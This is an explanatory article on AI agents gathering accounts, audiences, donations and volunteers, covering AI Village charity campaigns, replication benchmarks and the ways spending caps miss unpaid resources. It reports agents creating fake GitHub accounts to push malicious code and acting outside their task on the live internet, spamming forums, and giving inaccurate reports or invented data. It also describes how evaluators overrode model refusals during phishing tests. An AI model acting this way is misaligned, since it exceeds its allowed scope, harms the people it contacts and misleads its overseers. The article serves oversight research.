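# Empirical observations of AI agents gathering followers, donations, helpers and accounts

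## Followers, donations, helpers and accounts as resources for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, that can take a series of actions to pursue a goal. Agents working on the open internet can obtain useful things other than money. People subscribe to what the agents publish, donors give to a charity because an agent asked, volunteers run errands for them, and websites let them open accounts. Since 2023, AI companies, charities, researchers and private operators have run agents on the real internet, or in close copies of it, and recorded what the agents obtained. These records matter to people who supervise agents, because much of what an agent can gather this way would not appear in a budget or bank statement.

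The first widely shared agents, such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI in 2023, achieved little, as Nathan Labenz noted in *The AI Village*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The episode is about the AI Village, a project that supplies much of the public evidence on this subject. Its four agents had by then raised $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to a San Francisco park.

### How an agent acts on the web

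There is no settled definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes the existing definitions as nebulous, though most stress autonomy. The agents discussed here combine a language model with a surrounding program, the *scaffold*. The model takes in text and images and produces text, but it cannot click on anything itself. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, stores its notes, provides it with tools and carries out the commands it produces.

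Adam Binksmith describes one such scaffold in *How the AI Village works* (2026). If an agent has to register with a newsletter site, for example, the scaffold sends the model a prompt containing its situation, its goal, its notes, recent events and a screenshot of the sign-up page. The model replies with a command, such as clicking at a certain point on the screen. The server performs the click, takes a new screenshot and sends a new prompt, and the cycle repeats. Most agents in the Village can also type commands into the computer's terminal. According to AI Digest's profile page *Claude Fable 5*, one agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had performed 61,342 computer actions in 790 hours by early November 2026, a little over one a minute.

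A model keeps nothing between sessions except what the scaffold feeds back to it. Each agent in the Village writes down what it needs to keep about every 40 actions, and shortens its notes when they grow too long. Christine Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, found in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026) that this shortening tends to keep conclusions but lose the doubts attached to them. It can also remove the record of something the agent has, such as an account, which the agent then can't use even though it still exists.

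### What each resource lets an agent do next

An *account* lets an agent post, send mail, publish a newsletter or open a shop under a name that the site recognises. Having one account often helps an agent get others. The Village's staff give every agent a Google account, and some agents have used Google's sign-in button to join Twitter, the newsletter platform Substack and Printful, which prints merchandise to order.

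An *audience* lets an agent reach many people at once. Followers, subscribers and regular viewers have already chosen to see what the agent publishes, so it can make a request to them without finding each person's address. Some may go on to give money, buy something or offer help. An audience is harder to measure than an account, because a follower count includes people who never read what the agent publishes.

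*Helpers* can do physical tasks, which an agent on a rented server cannot, and things that law or custom reserves for people, such as signing a contract or showing a passport. For a public event in San Francisco in June 2026, the agents drew up schedules, web pages and print designs. Larissa Schiavo, an event organiser whom AI Digest had assigned to assist them, signed the venue's rental agreement, did the shopping and went to a FedEx shop when her printer broke, according to the model-written summary in AI Digest's *Village Echoes*.

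*Donations* are gifts of money made in response to an agent's appeal, and the money often goes to someone else. In the Village's first campaign, the agents set up a page on the fundraising site JustGiving for the charity Helen Keller International. A year later, Claude Sonnet 4.6 posted an appeal for Doctors Without Borders on a forum for bots. Such a campaign gives the agent no money to spend, though it may gain a list of supporters and a record it can point to. Agents on the platform iLands, by contrast, have to pay for their own computing. Dagens PS reported in *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för "överlevnad"* (2026) that 173 of them had gone dormant by September 2026 after running out of money.

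### Why a spending cap misses them

A *spending cap* restrains an agent by limiting how much money it may pay out. The cap works by checking each payment against the remaining budget, so it doesn't limit resources the agent gets without paying. Suppose an agent with a $100 cap persuades ten volunteers to work two hours each on its project. At a nominal wage of $20 an hour, the agent has obtained 10 × 2 × $20 = $400 of labour, four times its cap, with no recorded spending.

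Donations avoid the cap in another way, since the money passes from donor to charity without entering the agent's budget. Most social media accounts are free to open, and followers are free unless the agent buys advertising to attract them.

Valuing unpaid help at a nominal wage shows the gap only roughly. Signing a venue contract might take a minute, worth 33 cents at $20 an hour, but the agent can't get the venue without the signature. Spending caps do apply as soon as an agent rents a computer, pays for advertising or hires someone. A supervisor who also wants to control unpaid resources needs to limit whom the agent may contact or where it may register. The AI Village eventually adopted a limit on contact.

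### Why many goals make such resources useful

Before language-model agents existed, Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. One of these is acquiring resources, because resources make almost any goal easier to reach. Omohundro wrote about space, time, matter and energy, but the same reasoning applies to followers and volunteers. A large mailing list would help one agent sell T-shirts and another promote a malaria charity. The argument is about what would be useful to a capable agent that plans well. A given language model may not recognise that resources are useful or act on it, and gathering them may take too long to be worthwhile when the goal is small or the deadline is near.

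There are three questions to ask about any agent and any resource: whether the agent can get it, whether the agent tries to when told, and whether it tries to without being told. Evidence on one of these is easy to mistake for evidence on another. The Village's staff told agents to raise as much money for charity as they could, so the donations that followed don't show that the agents would have sought money unprompted. A failure to get a resource may also mean only that the agent didn't try. Shoshannah Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, neglected their assigned goals for weeks at a time to work on spreadsheets. An agent doing this gains no followers, even if it could have gained some by trying.

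### Attempts, successes, use and attribution

Four measures make the cases comparable. *Attempts* are the emails an agent sends, the forms it fills in and the appeals it posts. *Successes* are the attempts that produce the resource, and they can be far fewer. Tekofsky reports that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails during two projects in autumn 2025, but only dozens got through because the rest went to addresses that did not exist. A delivered email may still not lead to a reply, a sign-up or a donation.

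It also matters whether the agent keeps and uses what it gets. Binksmith mentions that an agent will sometimes stop recording in its notes that it has a Twitter account, and never post there again. That account would count as a success on the day it was registered, but a month later it is of no use to the agent.

*Attribution*, deciding how much of a result was due to the agent and how much to the people around it, is the hardest of the four to settle. Someone else may have supplied the account, suggested the plan, done the physical work or brought the crowd. Tekofsky calls the Village's later achievements of 2025 almost fully autonomous, and adds that Village viewers were often the agents' audience and customers. Before the June 2026 event, sign-ups rose to 37 after AI Digest sent its own newsletter. Some of that reach came from the hosts, so the number of sign-ups alone would overstate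 the agents' own reach.

### The AI Village and its rules

AI Digest, a charity that produces demonstrations and explainers of what AI can do, started the Village on 1 April 2025. Binksmith announced it a week later in *Introducing the AI Village* (2025) as four agents with a computer, a group chat and a single ambitious goal of raising money for charity. Each agent still has its own Linux computer with internet access, shares a chat with the other agents, and keeps its memory when the goal changes. Staff also give each one a Google Workspace account, with email and documents, and an account on the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent that later joins Substack or Twitter through Google is therefore using an account that people registered for it.

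Staff assign goals by posting a message in the chat. In 2025 they set a new goal every one to four weeks, including fundraising, running an experiment on human subjects and building a following on Substack. By mid-2026 goals usually changed weekly, but then a single goal, to make as much profit as possible from a merchandise store, ran from 6 July to 6 November. In some weeks the agents choose their own goals. Staff otherwise intervene little, sending perhaps one to four steering messages a week, according to Binksmith. They pay the computing and infrastructure costs, which were around $10,000 a month in June 2026, so a Village agent does not need to earn money to keep running.

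The project has grown. The agents first ran for two hours each weekday, and AI Digest's timeline shows three hours from July 2025 and four from October. In June 2026 Binksmith still gave four hours, with more than 15 agents. A later revision of the same text, on the AI Village newsletter's site, gives eight hours, from 9am to 5pm Pacific time, and Kozobarich counted 27 agents. By late November 2026, *Claude Fable 5.1*, AI Digest's profile of a newer agent, had charts naming 38 agents, some of them perhaps no longer active. It also listed 501 active hours for that agent over 64 days, which fits an eight-hour day. The agents were then compiling a census of AI agents at work across the internet. Their models come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and several other developers.

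Anyone can watch the sessions and read the chat, and since June 2026 researchers have been able to download the full transcripts. Claude models write many of the shorter summaries on the site, and AI Digest warns that these may contain inaccuracies. One summary lists about 25 people at the 2025 park event in San Francisco, while Tekofsky reports 23.

At first, viewers could both read and write in the group chat. They got stuck agents moving again, sent them on errands and occasionally trolled them. Staff later closed the chat to outsiders, but their accounts differ on when. Binksmith gives April to August 2025 as the open period. Tekofsky places the closure midway through a contest between the agents' merchandise stores, which AI Digest's timeline dates from 26 June to about 16 July. This makes it unclear how much viewers could have helped with what the agents achieved that summer, particularly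 the store sales. Tekofsky lists the $200 in sales among the results obtained with the chat closed, although by Tekofsky's own account viewers could still post for part of the contest. The September 2025 experiment, which had 39 human participants, took place after the chat had closed on either account.

People still email the agents suggestions, even though the chat is closed. In 2026, one viewer who could read the chat but not post in it had Claude Fable 5 relay her questions and feedback to dozens of other agents.

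Agents now need staff approval before they write to a stranger or post on a site meant for people. They submit the recipient and the text, and staff approve the request if they think the message would be of substantial value to the person receiving it. Replies to people who wrote first are exempt, as are messages to AI systems outside the Village. AI Digest tightened its rules after agents repeatedly overestimated how welcome their messages would be. In December 2025, for example, agents sent unsolicited thank-you emails, which the software developer Simon Willison documented.

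The approval rule makes counts of helpers and donors harder to interpret, because a low count may now reflect refusals by staff as much as any weakness or reluctance in the agent. According to Binksmith, the agents still have working email accounts, and when staff turn down a request, a prompt tells the agent not to go ahead. Messages can still be sent by mistake. Claude Fable 5 once emailed a stranger because of a faulty tag, then wrote to apologise.

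## Laboratory tests of opening accounts, renting computers and passing identity checks

Researchers were testing whether agents could get accounts and computers two years before the AI Village began. Their main concern was *autonomous replication*, in which an AI system obtains money and computers and runs copies of itself on those computers without human help. Much of this would be ordinary administrative work, such as signing up for an email address and renting and paying for a server. Banks and payment services would also want to confirm who the customer was through an *identity check*, often called "know your customer" or KYC. Laboratory tests split the work into separate tasks and score an agent on each one.

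### METR's 2023 pilot

METR, an evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, ran one of the early tests. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) had four agents attempt twelve tasks each, for a total of 48 runs. Three agents ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

To meet METR's standard for replication, a system would have to earn money, use it to get more computing power, install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on new machines, and change its approach when a plan failed. The twelve tasks were easier than this, ranging from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack from start to finish. An agent that could replicate on the open internet should manage most or all of them, so an agent that failed most of them was probably far from replicating,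 though passing all twelve would not have shown that an agent was close.

A person oversaw each run. Overseers generally gave no help, but they checked any action that would affect the outside world before allowing it, and in rare cases they blocked the action and simulated its result. In the phishing task, for example, the agent had to obtain the university login of a real student, who had agreed to take part. Overseers redirected the agent's emails to themselves and decided how the student would respond.

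The overseers also overrode refusals by changing the agent's reply so that the run could continue. Agents often refused part of a task because OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to turn down unethical requests. In one phishing run, refusals were overridden ten times, in about 6% of the agent's actions. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to know what the agents could do, whether or not they were inclined to do it. The simplest agent's prompt even gave it the ultimate goal to "gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible".

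Only nine of the 48 runs ended in full success, and those nine covered just four tasks. All four agents found the password. Two made a phone call through the online calling service Twilio, two found an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks. The results were poor on the tasks that involved getting or using a resource, even though METR had supplied most of the accounts:

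| Task | What METR supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make a phone call through Twilio | Twilio account | Two agents succeeded |
| Set up a Bitcoin wallet | No account | None succeeded; one created a wallet but couldn't work out how to get at its credentials |
| Run a language model on a rented server | Amazon cloud account | None succeeded; one started a server and downloaded relevant code |
| Retrain a language model to handle longer texts | Amazon cloud account | None succeeded |
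| Obtain a student's login by phishing | Email account and debit card | None succeeded |

METR supplied accounts because the agents often failed to open them with web services such as email providers. If every task had started with a sign-up page, that weakness could have hidden what the agents could do afterwards. The pilot therefore has less evidence about opening accounts than about using them.

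The limited evidence comes mostly from single runs. During one phishing attempt, an agent tried to sign up with two web-hosting companies. A security check deterred it at the first, and at the second it kept clicking the wrong part of the page. In another run, the overseer ended a browsing session when the agent met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from programs. The agent tried other approaches but didn't complete the task.

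Many of the failures had little to do with security. Agents repeated the same failing command, invented names and email addresses, or decided that valid login details were wrong. Agents that could hand part of a job to a helper agent frequently left out the credentials the helper needed. An agent that makes such mistakes can have an account and still be unable to use it, like the Village agents that lost track of accounts missing from their notes.

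### Why the pilot could not clear the next models

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their four agents were far from being able to replicate. They were much less sure about the next generation of models, by which they meant models trained with about 100 times the effective compute. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power.

One reason was the scaffold. METR had built its agents with moderate effort from publicly known techniques, and how often agents loop or invent results can depend on how a prompt presents the problem. A better scaffold might prevent some of these failures without changing the model.

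Further training might also help, even if the developer had another purpose. METR compared an early version of GPT-4 with the version OpenAI released after training it to be more helpful and less harmful. The released version completed a few more tasks, but it could also process more text at once, so the extra training may not explain the whole difference.

Predicting how larger models would perform was harder, because Kinniment and colleagues knew of no evidence that results on tests like theirs improve smoothly as models grow. Eight of the twelve tasks had no successes, so the scores on them showed no trend and couldn't distinguish a model that was close to passing from one that was far from it. METR therefore advised testing models at intermediate points during training, and suggested that later evaluators look for tasks on which performance improves gradually.

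### The UK institute's replication scores

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since measured how performance changed across generations of models. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations related to replication, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks results on 11 of them. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

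AISI normally ran each task ten times per model, while METR's agents attempted each task only once, so AISI's scores are better evidence of how reliably a model can do a task. The two sets of tasks differ too much to compare the scores directly, but AISI's low starting scores in 2023 are consistent with METR's results.

In the third quarter of 2025, the five highest-scoring models did best at the parts of replication that involved obtaining money and computing power, but they struggled to install copies on rented computers and to keep access to those computers.

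AISI gives passing KYC (identity) checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider as examples of RepliBench tasks. The 60% figure is an average over different kinds of task, so a model could reach it while failing every identity check. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks private to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't easily judge how closely a task resembles a real bank's procedure.

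### What simplified tasks leave out

AISI describes the tasks as simplified versions of real actions. In December 2025 it considered models unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, which would require completing several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

A rough calculation shows how much an agent's chance of replicating depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose replication takes four independent steps and the agent succeeds at each 60% of the time. It then completes all four in 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of attempts. If it gets two tries at each step, its chance of passing a step rises to 1 − 0.4² = 84%, and its chance of completing all four rises to about 50%. Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, so the actual figures would differ. After a failure in a laboratory, the next run usually starts afresh, but a real bank or cloud company may close the account, block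 the applicant or look more closely at the next application.

Simulations also leave out some of what real people and institutions do. A person who plays the target of a phishing email reacts as the test's instructions suggest, but a real target might ignore the message or report it. A simulated identity check can test whether an agent supplies what a form requires, but it is harder to simulate a bank that reviews the account a month later, compares it with other customers' records or telephones the applicant. An account that passes the first check may therefore be closed before the agent needs it.

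These tests can also make agents look weaker than they are. Success depends on *elicitation*, the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools and training to get a model's best performance. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate the most that models can do. When its staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for its cybersecurity tests, the same model's score rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Many real websites also require less proof of identity than a bank does, so a low score on bank-style checks would be weak evidence about whether an agent could join a newsletter site.

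Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could make AI systems hard to control. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies on it had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. None of the 19 studies did well on external validity, meaning how far a result carries over to real use.

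Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers can fully close this gap for the most dangerous abilities. The most realistic test of replication would be to let a system try it on the open internet, which is what the tests are meant to help prevent. Their review covers only systems available by mid-2025, so it doesn't include the models in the studies below.

### Results from 2026

Newer studies have used different tasks, so their results can't simply be added to AISI's series, but they cover some of what RepliBench leaves out.

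One test involved a real company, Apple. For *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), researchers gave an agent access to an Apple developer account and had it publish an app. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a simple breathing-exercise app, write and host a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later, and it went live on the App Store.

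People intervened five times. Once, the agent couldn't find login details that the researchers had supplied, and it continued after asking for help. The researchers attributed the other four interventions to Apple's rules, their own requirement that a person approve the release, and a software crash. Apple's rules required a person, for instance, to handle two-factor authentication, an extra confirmation at login.

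The researchers do not count those four interventions as shortcomings of the agent. That is reasonable for a test of whether it can build and submit an app, but less so for a test of whether an agent could hold a developer account by itself, because the authentication step would have stopped it. The researchers also suspect that their framing of the test encouraged the agent to avoid visible requests for help, even if that meant inventing data, which would make the number of requests a poor measure of how much help an agent needs.

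In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), researchers told agents to set up copies on other machines in an isolated network. The benchmark-tracking site Wizwand has figures from May 2026 that appear to come from this study, on a page titled *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs* (2026). Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a copy able to respond in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, reached 33%, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scored zero.

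The percentages seem to leave out runs in which the model refused. Claude Opus 4.6 refused four of its 40 runs, and its 81% success rate matches 29 successes in the remaining 36 runs but no whole number of successes in 40. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, so counting refusals as failures would lower its success rate from 33% to about 15%. The higher figure is more useful for judging what the model can do, but the lower one better reflects how often a person who gave it this instruction would get a successful result.

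AISI found in 2025 that running copies was one of the models' weak points, and the results for Claude suggest rapid improvement there. But these agents got their computers by breaking into them, so they did not have to open an account, pay a bill or prove their identity. The network was also isolated, so there was no cloud company that might notice the intruder and shut the machine down. Neither this study nor the App Store test put an agent through a bank's identity check, so AISI's 2025 work remains the more direct evidence on that ability, although it gives no separate pass rate for it.

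In early 2026, keeping control of computers still looked harder for AI agents than getting them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small deployments without permission but could not make them highly robust. METR expected this to change substantially within months. In October, Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) still described a full escape by an AI system as hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. Most agents also don't need to find their own computers, because a human operator typically provides their computing power (*Self-Sovereign Agent*, 2026).

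According to the website Live in the Future, Anthropic once treated replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it in late 2024 and dropped it from the relevant list of thresholds in February 2026. A company has less reason to publish regular scores for an ability once it no longer ties safeguards to it.

### Ability without instructions

Agents in all these tests were following instructions, so the tests measure ability rather than inclination. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even a perfect RepliBench score would not mean a model would try to replicate spontaneously. At the end of 2025, AISI had no evidence of a model doing so.

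In July 2026, a test unrelated to replication produced some evidence about accounts by accident. AISI was running seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some of the developers' safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents taking actions outside the task on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. No one had told the agents to open accounts, but one created fake GitHub accounts to win approval for malicious code, which a human maintainer rejected. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

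The incident shows that this can happen, but not how often. AISI stresses that it saw only a few such events, under unusual conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. AISI can't yet tell how well the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The agents wanted the accounts so they could finish the challenge, and there is no sign that they were trying to replicate. GitHub also doesn't ask new users for the kind of identification that a bank requires.

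Less is public about attempts to get money. In 2026 the office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic about questions the company had not fully answered after its own security incidents. One was how an Anthropic model had "attempted to obtain funds" and how close it had come to succeeding.

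## The AI Village charity fundraisers of 2025 and 2026

The agents in the AI Village have run two charity fundraisers, one in April and May 2025 and another in April 2026. The second used newer, more capable models but raised $510, about a quarter of the $1,984 raised by the first.

### The 2025 campaign

Staff let the four original agents choose the charity. Each agent ran on a different model: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The campaign lasted 30 working days, as Tekofsky recounts in *Season 1 Recap*, and the group chat was still open to viewers.

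On the first day the agents chose Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements to children in sub-Saharan Africa. They had looked at cost-effectiveness figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited an estimate of $3,500 per life saved. They later added the Malaria Consortium, which gives young children preventive medicine during the malaria season. According to AI Digest's model-written summary, they added it for donors in the EU who couldn't give to a US-based charity.

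Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the first donation page on JustGiving, opened a Twitter account and posted regularly. It took questions from the public, sent out a press release and wrote a post for the Effective Altruism Forum. Its most successful tweets were a parody in which executives of a mosquito company panicked about donations to prevent malaria.

The other three agents achieved much less. While Claude 3.7 Sonnet was setting up a JustGiving page, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to do the same and failed. o1 commented on Reddit so that it would be allowed to post appeals there, but Reddit suspended its account before it could. GPT-4o kept pausing itself, and staff couldn't work out why.

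Staff replaced all three during the campaign as newer models came out. GPT-4.1 took over from GPT-4o on the 12th day, o3 from o1 on the 13th, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 23rd. o3 made images for the campaign. Gemini 2.5 Pro shared a banner image through the file-sharing service LimeWire, after the agents had repeatedly failed to share files with one another. GPT-4.1 stayed awake but gave incorrect reports of what the others were doing, and staff eventually asked it to go back to sleep.

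The agents spent a good part of the campaign's 60 hours on things other than fundraising. They wrote planning documents and progress trackers until staff urged them to stop. Several typed an email's subject into the recipient field. Chat visitors asked for games of Wordle, a four-day itinerary for Warsaw and maths exercises in Spanish, and the agents often obliged.

The agents also failed to turn donors into contacts they could approach again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to send thank-you emails because thanking donors makes them more likely to give again. It wrote the message in Gmail and then invented an email address to send it to. A person had to explain that the address wasn't real and that troubleshooting wouldn't help. Tekofsky sees this as part of a wider weakness, which is that agents attempted tasks without checking whether they had what they needed. The agents didn't discover until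 Day 35 that each of them had its own computer.

On 9 May 2025, the last day, the agents posted an appeal on the EA Forum that began "Last Chance to Make a Difference!" By then Helen Keller International had received $1,481 from 17 supporters and the Malaria Consortium $503 from nine. The agents had set a target of $3,500 for each charity, so they had raised 28% of their combined target. One reader replied with a link to a news article about JustGiving's fees and suggested not donating through the site. Tekofsky gives the same totals as the appeal for the end of the fundraiser, so the appeal probably raised nothing.

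### The 2026 campaign

For the Village's first anniversary, the agents chose to raise money for Doctors Without Borders (MSF). Claude Opus 4.6 set up an Every.org donation page with a $5,000 target. The other agents on the campaign were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote most of the campaign's updates on Dev.to, a blogging site for programmers, under the username gemini-3-1-pro. Several of these posts describe a campaign by 12 agents, but gemini-3-1-pro's *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (2026) lists only the four. The Village's other agents were in a separate chat room, where they spent much of their time on a role-playing game, according to AI Digest's summary of the period. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 joined the fundraisers near the end.

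People soon objected to how the agents promoted the campaign. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) introduced it in a comment on the EA Forum, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed with updates on the total. Someone on the forum pointed the agents to its rules and told them that their comments were promotional and might count as spam. Other readers downvoted the updates.

Binksmith then told the agents not to contact people who hadn't asked to hear from them, including by posting on websites where nobody had shown interest in their posts. In *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (2026), gemini-3-1-pro described cancelling a plan to promote the campaign on IndieHackers, a site for people who run small online businesses. Moderators at the blogging site Hashnode deleted one of the agent's posts for breaking their guidelines.

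The agents turned to sites that welcome bots. Claude Opus 4.6 commented on hundreds of posts on ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for AI agents. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that ClawPrint had 37 writers and 187,460 comments, all but 190 of them by Claude Opus. Few people were likely to see a fundraising appeal there, and the other agents hardly replied.

On 14 April, staff replaced the ban with a tool for requesting approval to contact people. A fault in the tool lost all of that day's requests, and Tekofsky fixed it the next day. According to *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), several requests were still unanswered some time later.

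Tekofsky also encouraged the agents to do something more creative than posting links. They expanded the campaign website to 29 pages and made two YouTube videos, a trivia game about MSF, and a memory game about medical supplies. They also wrote a guide to getting an employer to match a donation and a poem that visitors could unlock when donations reached $500. In *New YouTube Video* (2026), gemini-3-1-pro offered donors free code reviews and custom scripts.

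### A record that the agents had not broken

For the first part of the campaign, the agents were trying to beat $232, a figure they had seen on one agent's page and mistaken for the total raised in 2025. The actual total, which AI Digest had published in its recap of the first campaign, was more than eight times as high.

On 8 April 2026, with donations at $205, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) asked for one more donor to help beat "last year's record of $232". Two days later the total reached $235, and the agent announced the result in a post titled *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!* The campaign was due to end that afternoon, so the agents set a new target of $250 for the last few hours, then continued the campaign past the deadline.

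Binksmith corrected the mistake on 14 April. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote an earlier post about reaching $280 as *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026). But the agent's Dev.to profile still listed another post under its original title, which began "WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed".

The agents had reported their own donations accurately, as far as the records show, but they had made the wrong comparison. Anyone who relied on their posts between 10 and 14 April would have concluded that the new models had raised more than the old ones.

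### Help from a supporter

A supporter known as Minuteandone affected the 2026 campaign at several points, even though the group chat was closed. While the agents were promoting the campaign to other AIs, Minuteandone suggested a more useful message, "Tell your human to donate to MSF." Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated this advice in its appeals on 10 April.

GPT-5.4 had assumed it couldn't open a YouTube channel, and opened one only after Minuteandone said it could. Minuteandone also noticed that links under the videos were cut off, and suggested making a game. Another of Minuteandone's complaints was that a tool on the website for producing thank-you letters was close to lying, because the letters weren't personal and didn't come from the agents. According to AI Digest's summary, the agents made changes each time.

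Tekofsky regards the closed chat as a chance to see what the agents could do with full autonomy. The agents had more autonomy than in 2025, but a volunteer still gave them ideas and tested their work, and staff corrected their target and pushed them to be more inventive. The agents did the writing, programming and video production themselves. There is no record of how many donations came from the ideas that people gave them.

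### Who gave in 2026

By the third week of the campaign, the agents' published updates showed roughly when the money had arrived. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) posted the first two totals on the EA Forum and the next four on Dev.to. The last total is AI Digest's final figure.

| Date in 2026 | Total raised | Donors | Average from each new donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | $65 | 2 | $33 |
| 7 April | $115 | 3 | $50 |
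| 8 April | $205 | 5 | $45 |
| 10 April | $235 | 6 | $30 |
| After 14 April | $320 | 12 | $14 |
| During a 48-hour appeal | $350 | 14 | $15 |
| End of campaign | $510 | 17 | $53 |

Nearly half the money came from the first six donors, before the agents had made the videos and games. The next eight gave an average of about $14. The last three gave almost a third of the total, so a few larger gifts had a big effect on the amount raised. The averages assume that nobody gave twice.

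The donation site Every.org lists $505 from 16 supporters on its page for Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), close to the agents' total of $510 from 17 donors. The agents also counted gifts made through DonorDrive, MSF's own fundraising system, which probably explains the difference.

Some donors left messages on the fundraiser's page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), which carries the name Claude Opus 46 Model. Most of the visible messages are mainly about the agents, and some don't mention MSF at all. One donor called the agents "precious" and told them to enjoy the process, and another wrote them a poem. People who leave messages may like the agents more than other donors do, but the messages fit what Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, that people were happy to do things for the agents because they liked them.

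The messages also suggest that contact with other AIs was of some use. One gift came jointly from a person and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, who had both met the Village's agents during an earlier project. Another donor had helped Gemini 3.1 Pro verify an account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, before the appeal.

### Smaller gifts, and perhaps fewer donors

The two campaigns compare as follows:

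| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Supporters | 26 | 17 |
| Average gift | $76 | $30 |
| Target | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Share of target reached | 28% | 10% |

The 2026 campaign raised about 26% as much as the 2025 campaign because it had fewer supporters and they gave less on average. The number of supporters fell from 26 to 17, about 65% of the 2025 number, and the average gift fell to about 39% of its 2025 size (30/76.31).

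Smaller gifts reduced the 2026 total more than having fewer donors did. The agents would have raised about $1,300 in 2026 if their 17 donors had given the 2025 average, but only $780 if they had matched 2025's 26 donors at the 2026 average.

The fall in the number of donors is also uncertain, because the 2025 figure of 26 combines the supporters of two separate pages and counts twice anyone who gave to both charities. If all nine of the Malaria Consortium's supporters had also given to Helen Keller International, only 17 people would have donated in 2025, the same number as in 2026. The average per person in 2025 would then have been $117, and smaller gifts would explain all of the fall in the amount raised.

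One generous donor could also have raised the 2025 average considerably. For example, a single $500 gift would have made up a quarter of that year's total, and the other gifts would have averaged $59. Only a list of individual gifts could show whether most donors were more generous in 2025 or just a few were.

Every.org's page for MSF also lists a campaign for an event called NetHackathon X, which raised $1,050 from 15 supporters. That is about twice the $510 the agents raised, from slightly fewer people. The organisers may have started with a larger or wealthier audience, so the comparison is little evidence of fundraising skill. It does suggest that the agents' total was modest even for a campaign with so few donors.

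### What the campaigns cost to run

Both campaigns probably raised less than it cost to run the agents. In mid-2025, Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the Village was spending about $3,000 a month on inference, the computing used to generate the models' responses. At that rate, inference for the 38 calendar days of the first campaign would have cost about $3,800.

In *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed the Village, put the price of running it continuously at $400,000 a year, or about $46 an hour. At that rate, sixty hours would cost about $2,700, somewhat less than the estimate above. On the two estimates, the agents raised between 50 and 75 cents for every dollar of computing. Both estimates are only a rough guide because they date from after the campaign, when staff had already replaced some of the models.

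The cost of the 2026 campaign is harder to estimate. The figure of around $10,000 a month for the whole Village dates from June, when it had more than 15 agents. Three weeks at that rate would cost about $7,000. Only four of about 12 agents worked on the campaign for most of April, so its share would be a third of that, or roughly $2,300. The agents would have raised about 22 cents per dollar spent. The campaign's share may have been higher, because some models cost far more to run than others and Claude Opus 4.6 was producing thousands of comments.

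These sums exclude staff costs. In *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, the charity AI Digest asked for $0.8 million to fund its team of three and all its projects for a year from May 2025, or about $67,000 a month. The Village was only one of those projects.

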